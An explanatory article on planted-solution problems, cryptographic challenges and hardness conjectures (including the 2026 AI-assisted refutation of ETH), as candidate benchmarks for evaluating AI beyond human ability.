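# Hard problems with known answers: planted solutions and cryptographic challenges as measures of difficulty beyond human ability

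## What is a problem with a planted answer, and what is it for?

A problem with a planted answer is one whose maker picks the answer first and then builds the question around it. In the simplest case, the maker multiplies two primes, such as 89 and 97, and asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8633. The maker does one multiplication, while a solver who tries dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the twenty-fourth attempt. The difference hardly matters with primes this small, but when each has 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them in far less than a second, while no published method can recover them from the product in a practical time on existing machines.

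The number 8633 is an *instance*, meaning one concrete problem. The procedure of drawing two primes, recording them and multiplying them is a *generator*, and the pair 89 and 97 is the *planted solution*. The pair is also a *trapdoor*, meaning secret information that makes an otherwise hard instance easy. A planted solution and a trapdoor can be different. In the encryption system RSA, each encrypted message is an instance with the original message as its planted solution, and the trapdoor is the pair of primes that decrypts every message. Multiplying two large random primes is also a leading candidate for a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs.

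The same method works for other kinds of problem. Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, wrote out the binary multiplication of two unknown numbers as a list of logical constraints and fixed the output to the digits of a chosen product. Any assignment of true and false that satisfies the resulting formula gives the two factors. Many of the harder puzzles in *ASP-Bench* (2026), a set of logic puzzles for language models, were built by starting from a feasible solution and constructing the constraints around it. This guarantees that a puzzle has a solution but doesn't make it hard, and the *ASP-Bench* problems were deliberately kept within about 20 seconds of solver time.

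### Why researchers want them

An exam needs an answer key, and normally someone who can solve the problems writes it. This arrangement fails above the *human ceiling*, the level of difficulty beyond which no person can solve a problem or reliably grade an answer.

In physics the trouble starts well below that level. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 research-level problems whose answers were meant to be easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. About thirty physicists contributed problems, often by changing the parameters of a calculation they had already published. The best AI agent got 98% of the final answers right.

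In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine apparent model errors on six existing physics tests. For the three tests that draw on public exercises and examinations, they looked at questions on which the model GPT-5.6 Sol had seemingly failed every attempt. In 148 of 152 cases, the question, the reference answer or the grading program was at fault, and the other four were real mistakes by the model. So when a strong model disagrees with one of these answer keys on every attempt, the model is seldom wrong. Experts could settle these disagreements because people can solve the problems, but nobody could do so for problems beyond human ability.

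That region is the subject of *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which refers to "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the main proposals, including having AI systems debate before a weaker judge and splitting a hard evaluation into pieces that people can check.

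*Easy-to-hard generalization* is a different approach, in which researchers train a model on problems that people can label reliably and test whether the skill carries over to harder ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) distinguishes oversight methods, which try to improve the supervision that people give, from research on generalization, which looks for good performance where people cannot reliably supervise.

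Studies of this kind depend heavily on answer keys. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured success with a ratio they call the supervision gap recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the same hard test questions. "Easy" is the model's score after training on easy material, "Hard" is its score after training on hard material, and "Unsupervised" is its score with no training examples. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the ratio is 18/20, so easy training recovers 90% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found ratios between 70% and 100%, though later work has been less encouraging.

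The hard questions included college-level science and school arithmetic problems with six to eleven steps, for which people had written the answers. For problems beyond human ability, we cannot compute the ratio, because nobody can mark the test. The "Hard" term also requires hard training problems with correct labels.

A generator can produce any number of problems with answers for both testing and training, and each takes little computer time. It also largely removes the risk that a model has merely memorized the answers. There are more than 10^300 primes of 1,024 binary digits, so the product of two newly drawn at random has almost certainly never appeared in any training data. However, the training data certainly includes the textbook methods for factoring such products, and testing on new instances doesn't remove a model's familiarity with those methods.

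### Who knows the answer

People say that a problem has a "known answer" in situations that differ in an important way.

Someone who makes a semiprime (a product of exactly two primes) and keeps the factors knows the answer, and so can grade submissions, publish as many solved examples as a training run needs, and give partial credit, for instance for getting the leading digits of a factor right. But if a company reports that its model factored a number the company made, outsiders must trust the company that the factors did not leak.

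In a proof-of-work puzzle, nobody knows an answer beforehand, but anyone can check a proposed one. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The solver must find an input whose hash begins with, say, 20 zeros. Finding one takes about a million tries on average, and checking it takes a single evaluation. The person who sets the puzzle has no faster way to find an answer, so they must do the same search for every solved example they produce.

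*RSA factoring challenge* (Kaliski, 1991) announced cash prizes from RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption products, for factoring the RSA challenge numbers. An encyclopedia entry of the same title (Kaliski, 2005) counts 41 numbers on the original list, each the product of two primes of about equal length. The company generated its numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, which held the answers. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the two 135-digit factors of a number from a later round of the challenge, found with the AI model Claude. Readers could confirm the result with one multiplication, and nobody could have passed on the answer, because no copy had survived.

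Checking an answer takes little computation in each of these cases, so researchers choose between them based on other needs. Training a model on solved examples requires a generator that records the answer to each problem. A public demonstration of ability is more convincing if nobody already knew the factors of the number used.

Even when the maker keeps the planted solution, it may not be the only correct one. A semiprime has only one prime factorization, but a formula may have satisfying assignments its maker didn't know about. A fair grader therefore checks whether a submission solves the problem, without requiring it to match the stored answer.

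### Ways of being hard

A problem has *worst-case hardness* if some instances of each size are hard, even if most are easy. About 73% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so you can immediately find a factor of most random 300-digit numbers, but not of the product of two random 150-digit primes. A problem has *average-case hardness* if it is hard on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution, and the distribution is part of the claim. The 1991 challenge had a list for each kind of number. One contained the RSA numbers, which Kaliski described as the kind believed hardest to factor. The other contained "more-or-less 'random'" numbers, some of which might be quite easy to factor even when very large.

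A generator needs average-case hardness under the distribution it samples from, which is difficult to achieve. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026), which covers optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers, points out that naive random generation yields mostly easy instances and that one usually has to run a solver on an instance to learn how hard it is.

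Planting an answer can make a problem easier to solve. Jia, Moore and Strain (2007), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, note that the simplest way of building a logical formula around a hidden solution tends to produce easy problems, because the formula as a whole is biased towards that solution. A feature like this, which reveals the answer without the work the problem was meant to require, is a *shortcut*.

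*Asymptotic hardness* is how running time grows as instances get larger without limit, and *concrete hardness* is how long one instance of a given size takes to solve. Hen's formulas illustrate both. Between 8 and 27 binary digits per factor, the median running time of two standard logic solvers roughly doubled with every added digit, which is exponential growth if the pattern continues. At 27 digits the median run took about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Neither kind of hardness can be inferred from the other. For example, a method that needs 10^30 × n steps is faster than one that needs n² steps only when n exceeds 10^30. Computer scientists call the first method a *galactic algorithm*, meaning one that is faster only on inputs far too large ever to occur.

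Both figures also depend on the method of attack. The products behind Hen's largest formulas are around 10^16. A simple program will factor such a number in about a second by dividing it by each of the roughly 7.6 million primes below 2^27. This is no criticism of the benchmark, because Hen proposes the formulas as a test for logic solvers, not as a way of factoring. But the same hidden pair of primes can take three hours or one second to find, so a statement that an instance "takes three hours" is incomplete without the name of the solver.

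Cryptographers deal with this by rating an instance against the best attack they know. Its *security level* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations that attack needs, given in bits, so each additional bit doubles the work. *New RSA number factored*, a note from September 2026, puts the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260 at about 74 bits, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. It puts the 2,048-bit numbers that are now the recommended minimum for RSA encryption at 107 bits, or about ten billion times harder. Such a figure is one form of *hardness estimate*, a published forecast of the time or computation needed to solve an instance. The estimate for an unchanged instance can drop suddenly if someone finds a better attack.

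### Two open questions

Whether planted problems can stand in for tasks beyond human ability depends on two things, the first of which is whether their difficulty is guaranteed. A planted solution shows that the maker had an easy way to get the answer, but a clever solver might find another. Every figure given so far is based on the best method that somebody has tried or published, and a system more able than its supervisors might have a better one.

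The other question is whether the difficulty is of the relevant kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Factoring is about as crisp as a task can be, but Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system.

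The difficulty of factoring is also close to *structureless*, meaning that a near miss helps a solver no more than a wild guess. For example, 83 × 104 is 8632, one short of the target 8633, but knowing this doesn't help a solver find the factor 89. In much research work, by contrast, a partly right argument can be recognized and improved.

People and models also find different things hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of test questions from the answers of thousands of language models and found that it had little relation to human measures such as school grade. A model could therefore do well on factoring problems far beyond human ability, or fail at them completely, and it would still be unclear what to expect from the safety assessments it gives its overseers.

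## Is any problem guaranteed to be hard for every solver?

Nobody has yet proved that factoring, satisfying a formula with a hidden solution, or any other problem with quickly checkable answers is hard for every possible solver. A proof for any one of them would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

No single problem instance can be guaranteed hard for every solver, because some program could simply print its answer. For example, a program that prints "89 × 97" factors 8633 without calculating anything, and a similar program exists for every product of two primes, including those whose factors nobody knows. Theorists therefore define hardness for a generator of instances, which they call hard if every efficient method fails on nearly all the sufficiently large instances it produces.

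### What a guarantee would prove

"Efficient" here means *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does 8633 have a factor between 2 and 92?" is in NP because 89 proves the answer is yes. Every question in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

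If P = NP, answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. To factor 8633, a solver could ask whether it has a factor between 2 and 47 (no), then between 2 and 70 (no), and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Seven questions are enough to find 89. With 300-digit primes, the solver would need about 1,000 questions, each answerable in polynomial time. For a logical formula, the solver would ask whether a solution exists with the first variable set to true, set it to false if not, and move on to the next variable.

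A proof that no polynomial-time solver can solve a generator's problems would also prove that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, described the P versus NP question as still open on 28 November and reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

Theorists have proved that some other problems are hard. No polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every position of chess on an n × n board, but nobody knows a short, checkable proof that White wins. Theorists have also proved a bound for idealised hash functions, whose outputs are truly random, unlike those of real hash functions.

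Even a proof that P = NP might have no practical effect. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. If any program solves a checkable problem in polynomial time, Levin's method does too, but it can be slower by a factor that doubles with each bit of that program's length, so for a 1,000-bit program the factor could be 2^1000. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method for factoring has been available since 1973, but it is too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha made a similar point to Basu and Sabin, that almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

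### Solved problems and one-way functions

P ≠ NP would still not be enough to guarantee that hard problems with known answers exist. Such problems exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

Suppose f is a one-way function. The maker picks a random input s, computes x = f(s), and publishes x with the task of finding an input that f maps to x. The maker already has a solution, s, and anyone can check a proposed answer by evaluating f once. By the definition of a one-way function, every efficient solver almost always fails.

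Suppose someone has a generator of hard solved problems, a program that takes random bits r and outputs an instance together with its solution. Let f(r) be the instance alone. This function is easy to compute by running the generator and discarding the solution. Anyone who could invert f could find a string of bits that produces a given instance, run the generator on that string, and read off the solution. The string need not be the maker's original one, because the generator attaches a correct solution to every instance. Inverting f is therefore at least as hard as solving the instances, so f is one-way. In the factoring example, r is the randomness used to pick 89 and 97, and f(r) is 8633.

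A generator can produce reliably hard challenges even if some of its problems are easy. If every efficient solver fails on at least one instance in ten, the maker can require correct answers to 200 instances at once. A solver that works on each instance separately then succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that, for large enough instances, an efficient solver still almost always fails even if it works on all of them together.

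### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything proved by then, and nobody has ruled out any of them since.

| World | What is true there | Can a maker generate hard problems with answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | No |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but almost all those that anyone can efficiently generate are easy | No |
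| Pessiland | Some generators produce hard instances, but one-way functions do not exist | No, only hard problems without answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes, and with a trapdoor |

Impagliazzo illustrated the worlds with a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems that Gauss can't solve. In Pessiland, Grouse can find such problems but can't solve them either. For instance, Grouse might write down random logical constraints without knowing whether any solution exists. In Minicrypt, Grouse can also show the class the answer after Gauss gives up.

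In Pessiland, problems can be hard on average when instances are drawn without a planted solution, but every efficient way of planting a solution produces instances that some efficient solver can handle. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave Heuristica and Pessiland possible. Researchers have proved that random instances of certain lattice problems are as hard as the worst instances of a related problem, but the hardness of those worst instances is itself an assumption.

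If factoring is as hard as people believe, we live in Cryptomania, because Michael Rabin showed in 1979 how to base public-key encryption on it. The hardness of factoring is a conjecture, supported by decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm. The events of October 2026 show what can happen to such a conjecture.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The disproved conjecture was about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of constraints called clauses. Each clause names up to three variables, states a value of true or false for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its stated value. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try, but faster methods exist. Kovacs-Deak (2021) lists a deterministic one that takes about 1.33^n steps and a randomized one that takes about 1.308^n. For 100 variables,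 1.33^n is between two and three trillion, while 2^n is about 10^30.

Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that researchers could not lower the base of the exponential arbitrarily close to 1. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, states that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. ETH implies P ≠ NP and is a much stronger claim.

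Theorists used ETH to derive limits for many other problems. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another. If ETH held, nobody could do fundamentally better than trying every group of k points. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of ETH-based limits in the literature at "hundreds if not thousands".

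In October 2026 internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each proved the hypothesis false by finding a faster algorithm. For formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause, both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments, which also settles whether there are any. As Brunner and colleagues give it, the number of steps is

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero, so however small ε is, the exponent drops below εn for large enough n. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it equals 1 when n is 2^16 and one half when n is 2^256. The bound drops below 1.33^n only when the fraction is below about 0.41, which takes roughly 2^460 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

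### How the models found it, and who has checked it

The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October. An internal Claude model found it with 14 million output tokens (word fragments) and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's manuscript is dated 17 October, and the company announced the result on 26 October.

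As Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, the algorithm first turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of the strings it shares. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible choices of strings, where each term is the product of one entry from every table.

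The algorithm avoids adding up those terms one by one, which would be exhaustive search. Two nodes that share a string must agree on it, and the algorithm rewrites a whole set of these requirements as simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each simpler term takes little computation to evaluate if the calculation follows the right order. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

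Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and, in the best version, divides the exponent by √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the number of nodes to the fourth power. This is why the bound contains a square root and why the method starts to help only at enormous sizes.

Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they take it to mean. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, found that OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript, with log log n squared, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also checked the formal statement and judged that it correctly expresses the intended result.

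OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and outside experts as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study them. For ETH, Fortnow named Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams as the partners who would verify and study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis themselves. The three had not reported a verdict by 7 November 2026, according to a news report published that day, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*.

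By then the refutation no longer depended on their verdict. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within two days of the announcement. Late in November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another, which is 18 pages long according to Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass call their proof elementary and self-contained, and say that ChatGPT helped extensively but that the main ideas were their own.

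### Faster only on impossible inputs

Algorithms of this sort usually try every assignment when the input is too small for the clever method to work. Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version in the main text does this for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, achieves the bound quoted above, but it also tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula of that size. On every input that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm therefore does no better than trying every assignment.

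The Anthropic algorithm is galactic too. Majdoddin estimated that its proven bound improves on the best earlier algorithms only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Careful reworking lowered this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For formulas with as many clauses as variables, it lowered the threshold from 2^33858 clauses to 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Majdoddin also proved that, within a class of methods that includes the Anthropic recursion, no choice of components or constants gives a gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The proof uses a model that counts only the main term of the running time. This is good evidence that tuning the Anthropic method won't make it practical. But the class leaves out OpenAI's algorithm and some constructions that nobody has yet tried, so the result doesn't rule out a new idea.

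Disproving ETH in October did not make any formula that anyone can write down easier in practice. ETH had never implied that a particular formula was hard, because it was a worst-case claim that did not identify the hard formulas and left the constant ε unspecified. If ε had been one hundred-thousandth, the exponential factor for a formula with a million variables could have been as low as 2^10, or about a thousand. Even if ETH had been true with a large ε, planting a solution could have made a formula easy.

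The new algorithms don't help with factoring either, though one can write it as a formula, as Hen did. Schoolbook multiplication of two numbers with b binary digits each multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, so the formula has around b² variables. The exponent in the new bound is then b² times a slowly shrinking fraction. Trial division needs far fewer steps, at most 2^b.

### What else the refutation reaches

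Fortnow, in *Computational Complexity*, notes that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) or subset sum (choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total). Translating either problem into 3-SAT again adds too many variables.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that the speed-up extends to vertex cover, the problem of choosing a small set of points that touches every link in a network. It does not appear to extend to versions in which the chosen points must also be connected to one another. Expressing that condition in the usual way takes on the order of n × log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving.

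Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. It rules out algorithms whose running time has an exponent equal to the input length n raised to a power below 1, such as n^0.99. The exponent in the new bound is larger than n^0.99 once n is large, so the bound doesn't contradict the older conjecture. Brunner and colleagues show that many limits derived from ETH still hold under this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. They object to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". They also list weaker hypotheses to adopt if this one fails, ending with the case P = NP.

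### Other results of autumn 2026

Earlier in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) had refuted two more standard conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and theorists had conjectured that every method takes at least about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which they had conjectured takes at least about n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constants, a 3SUM list would need 2^1250 numbers before the new method was twice as fast as an n² one.

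Anthropic released a proof of a hardness result, VP ≠ VNP, in November, and OpenAI then released another. Basu and Sabin describe the result as a mathematical cousin of P versus NP. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the formula for the permanent is also that of the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants can be computed quickly, but the theorem shows that no procedure using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of every table.

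This result doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it doesn't guarantee that generated problems are hard. The theorem doesn't cover real programs, which can also inspect individual digits, compare numbers and choose what to do next. For those programs, P versus NP remains open. The theorem is also a worst-case result about procedures that must work for every table, and a maker who needs to know the answer can't use just any table. One way to plant a known permanent is to put zeros everywhere below the diagonal, which makes the permanent equal to the product of the diagonal entries, but a solver can then find the answer just as easily.

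## How can a formula hide its solution?

As with planting an answer in a table of numbers, planting one in a logical formula is easy, but the simplest method also makes the answer easy to find. Most work on better methods concerns 3-SAT.

A *literal* in a 3-SAT clause is a variable paired with a value, and it is true if an assignment gives the variable that value. One true literal satisfies the clause, so a clause with three variables rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set them. The *density* of a formula is its number of clauses divided by its number of variables.

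Formulas with randomly drawn clauses almost always have a solution at low density and almost never at high density. The change comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, or 854 clauses for 200 variables, and the hardest random formulas lie near it. A maker could draw formulas near this density and keep those with solutions, but planting avoids two problems with this method. The maker would have to solve each formula to know whether to keep it. *Using Algorithm Configuration Tools to Generate Hard SAT Benchmarks* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2018) also points out that competition organizers usually filter with a solver and a long time limit, so they keep only formulas which that solver can already solve.

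### Naive planting

The simplest generator works as follows:

1. Choose true or false at random for every variable. This is the hidden assignment.
2. Pick three variables at random and a random stated value for each.
3. Discard the clause if the hidden assignment makes all three literals false, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formula has the desired density.

Suppose the hidden assignment makes a true, b false and c true. Of the eight possible clauses on these variables, step 3 discards only the one with the literals "a false", "b true" and "c false". The literal for a matches its hidden value in four of the remaining seven clauses and has the opposite value in three, as do the literals for b and c. Each literal in the finished formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7.

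A solver can exploit this by counting how often each variable appears with each value. With four variables there are 32 possible clauses, and 28 of them survive step 3. In a formula containing all 28, each variable appears 21 times, 12 with its hidden value and 9 with the opposite one. Setting every variable to its more frequent value gives the hidden assignment.

A larger formula contains only a small random sample of the possible clauses, so the counts are noisier. At density 4.27, a variable appears about 13 times, and the majority value is right for roughly 70% of variables, compared with about 87% at density 20.

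The bias also helps solvers that don't count. WalkSAT, a *local search* solver, starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause, flips one of its variables and repeats. At the start, flipping a random variable in a violated clause moves the assignment towards the hidden one with probability 4/7.

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005) measured the effect at density 4.25 on formulas of 100 to 2,000 variables. WalkSAT's median number of flips grew roughly as n^1.3 on naively planted formulas and as n^2.8 on unplanted ones. Ten times as many variables required about 20 times as many flips with naive planting and about 600 times as many without planting.

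They also tried zChaff, a *systematic* solver, which sets one variable at a time, follows the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction. On formulas of 1,000 and 3,000 variables at densities from 20 to 60, zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer decisions with naive planting. Another systematic solver, Satz, gained much less, because it always tries "false" first and so does not use the bias.

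### Hiding two opposite assignments

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed also hiding the opposite assignment, which flips every variable. The generator then also discards clauses whose three literals are all true under the original assignment. Six of the eight clauses on any three variables remain, and each variable's literal agrees with the original assignment in three of them, so the probability of agreement is now exactly 1/2. Counting how often each variable appears with and without negation therefore reveals nothing about its hidden value.

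This made the formulas about as hard as unplanted ones for zChaff, and nearly as hard for WalkSAT. On formulas with 10,000 variables and densities near 4.2, WalkSAT could no longer finish within 100 million flips. Survey propagation, which estimates each variable's value by passing numerical messages between clauses and variables, solved these formulas up to a density of about 4.8, compared with 5.6 for naive planting.

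But WalkSAT's running time still grew only polynomially, as about n^2.7, because the formula contains information about pairs of variables. In each surviving clause, either one or two literals are true, so two literals from the same clause have different truth values two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time in an unbiased formula. Once a search happens to lean towards one of the two hidden assignments, this bias pushes it further in that direction.

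### Weighting the clauses

Jia and colleagues went back to a single hidden assignment. Their generator chooses each clause with probability proportional to q^t, where t is the number of literals in the clause that the assignment makes true and q is a number the maker picks. Setting q = 1 gives naive planting, and a smaller q makes clauses with several true literals rarer.

The right q follows from counting literals that agree with the hidden assignment and subtracting those that disagree:

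| True literals in the clause | Number of such clauses | Weight of each | Agreements minus disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | q | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | q² | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | q³ | +3 |

The bias vanishes when −3q + 3q² + 3q³ = 0. Dividing by 3q gives q² + q − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At this value, about 57% of clauses have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three.

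In the experiments, zChaff needed about as many decisions on these balanced formulas as on unplanted ones, at sizes up to 300 variables. Survey propagation, tested on formulas with 10,000 variables, failed on both kinds at a density of about 4.25. WalkSAT's median running time at density 5.5 grew exponentially with formula size in tests of up to 600 variables.

Jia and colleagues also made "deceptive" formulas, with q below 0.618, in which variables appear more often with the wrong value. With q = 0.4 and a density above 5, WalkSAT could not practically solve formulas of only 200 variables. But a bias towards the wrong value is still informative. With q = 0.3 and density 5.5, each literal agrees with the hidden assignment about 42% of the time. A solver designed to use this bias can give each variable its less frequent value and set about 73% of them correctly, slightly more than the majority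 count gets right on naive formulas at density 4.27.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) argue in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* that even the balanced formulas are easy for two other methods. These are simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse assignment, and belief propagation, a message-passing method related to survey propagation. Pairs of literals again give information about the hidden solution. With q = 0.618, two literals from the same clause have different truth values about 62% of the time.

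The difference c between the share of pairs that differ and the share that match is 0.236 here. The analysis by Krzakala and colleagues implies that the pairs reveal the hidden assignment once the density exceeds 1/(6c²), which is 2.99. Below that density, the formulas have so few clauses that simulated annealing solves them anyway. Jia and colleagues did measure exponential growth, but it depended on the solvers they used.

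### Quiet planting

Naive planting also produces formulas with many solutions more often than random drawing would, because each can arise from many different hidden assignments. This bias would be small if almost all random formulas of a given size and density had nearly the same number of solutions. Any property of almost all random formulas would then also hold for almost all planted ones, and vice versa. Planting is called *quiet* when this equivalence holds.

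Krzakala and Zdeborová described quiet planting in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). Their example was graph colouring, where a solver must colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. The simple recipe of colouring the points first and then linking only points of different colours is already quiet up to a certain density. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proves this for a class of problems with suitable symmetries and identifies the exact density at which quietness ends.

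For formulas, balanced weights make planting quiet at low enough densities. Krzakala and colleagues extended the analysis to clauses with more literals, for which the balancing value of q is closer to 1:

| Literals per clause | Random formulas lose their solutions at | Supported by rigorous results up to | Predicted quiet up to | Planted solution easy to approach above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.27 | 2.57 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
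| 4 | 9.93 | 7.31 | 8.40 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 21.12 | 17.62 | 19.30 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 39.03 | 41.3 | 111.1 |

The predictions come from the cavity method, a statistical physics technique that experts trust but have not fully proved for these formulas. The results in the rigorous column rely on earlier calculations by Achlioptas and others, which show that the weighted number of solutions varies little enough at those densities.

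Quiet planting makes a planted formula about as hard as a random one of the same density, so it is useful only at densities where random formulas are hard. With three literals per clause and these weights, planting stops being quiet at 2.99 clauses per variable, well below the hard region near 4.27. With six literals per clause, it stays quiet up to 41.3, close to the satisfiability threshold of 43.4.

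Planted formulas can be hard even at densities where planting is no longer quiet. With four literals per clause and a density of 10.5, a random formula would have no solution, so a planted formula's only solutions are near the hidden one. Krzakala and colleagues argue that local search and message passing take exponential time to find these solutions, but they do not claim that every algorithm would.

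### Parity equations

A maker can also remove the information in the pairs by using only clauses with one or three true literals. Two literals from the same clause then have the same truth value exactly half the time. These clauses come from parity equations such as "x + y + z is odd", where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Four clauses express each equation, and each clause rules out one of the four combinations that violate the equation.

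*Equation Planting* (2019) describes a way to choose the variables in each equation. The maker shuffles the list of n variables three times, puts the three shuffled lists side by side, and makes each row an equation, starting again if any row repeats a variable. Every variable then appears in exactly three equations. To plant an answer, the maker picks a hidden assignment and uses it to calculate whether each equation's sum is even or odd.

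Haanpää, Järvisalo and colleagues (2006), in *Hard Satisfiable Clause Sets for Benchmarking Equivalence Reasoning Techniques*, give an example with four variables and the hidden assignment 1, 0, 1, 1:

- x₀ + x₁ + x₃ is even
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even
- x₀ + x₂ + x₃ is odd
- x₀ + x₁ + x₂ is even

Adding the first two equations shows that x₀ + x₂ is even. The third equation then gives x₃ = 1, the fourth gives x₁ = 0, and the first gives x₀ = 1, so x₂ is also 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns. For n variables, it takes at most about n³ elementary steps. With 300 variables, that is at most about 27 million steps, which a computer performs in a fraction of a second.

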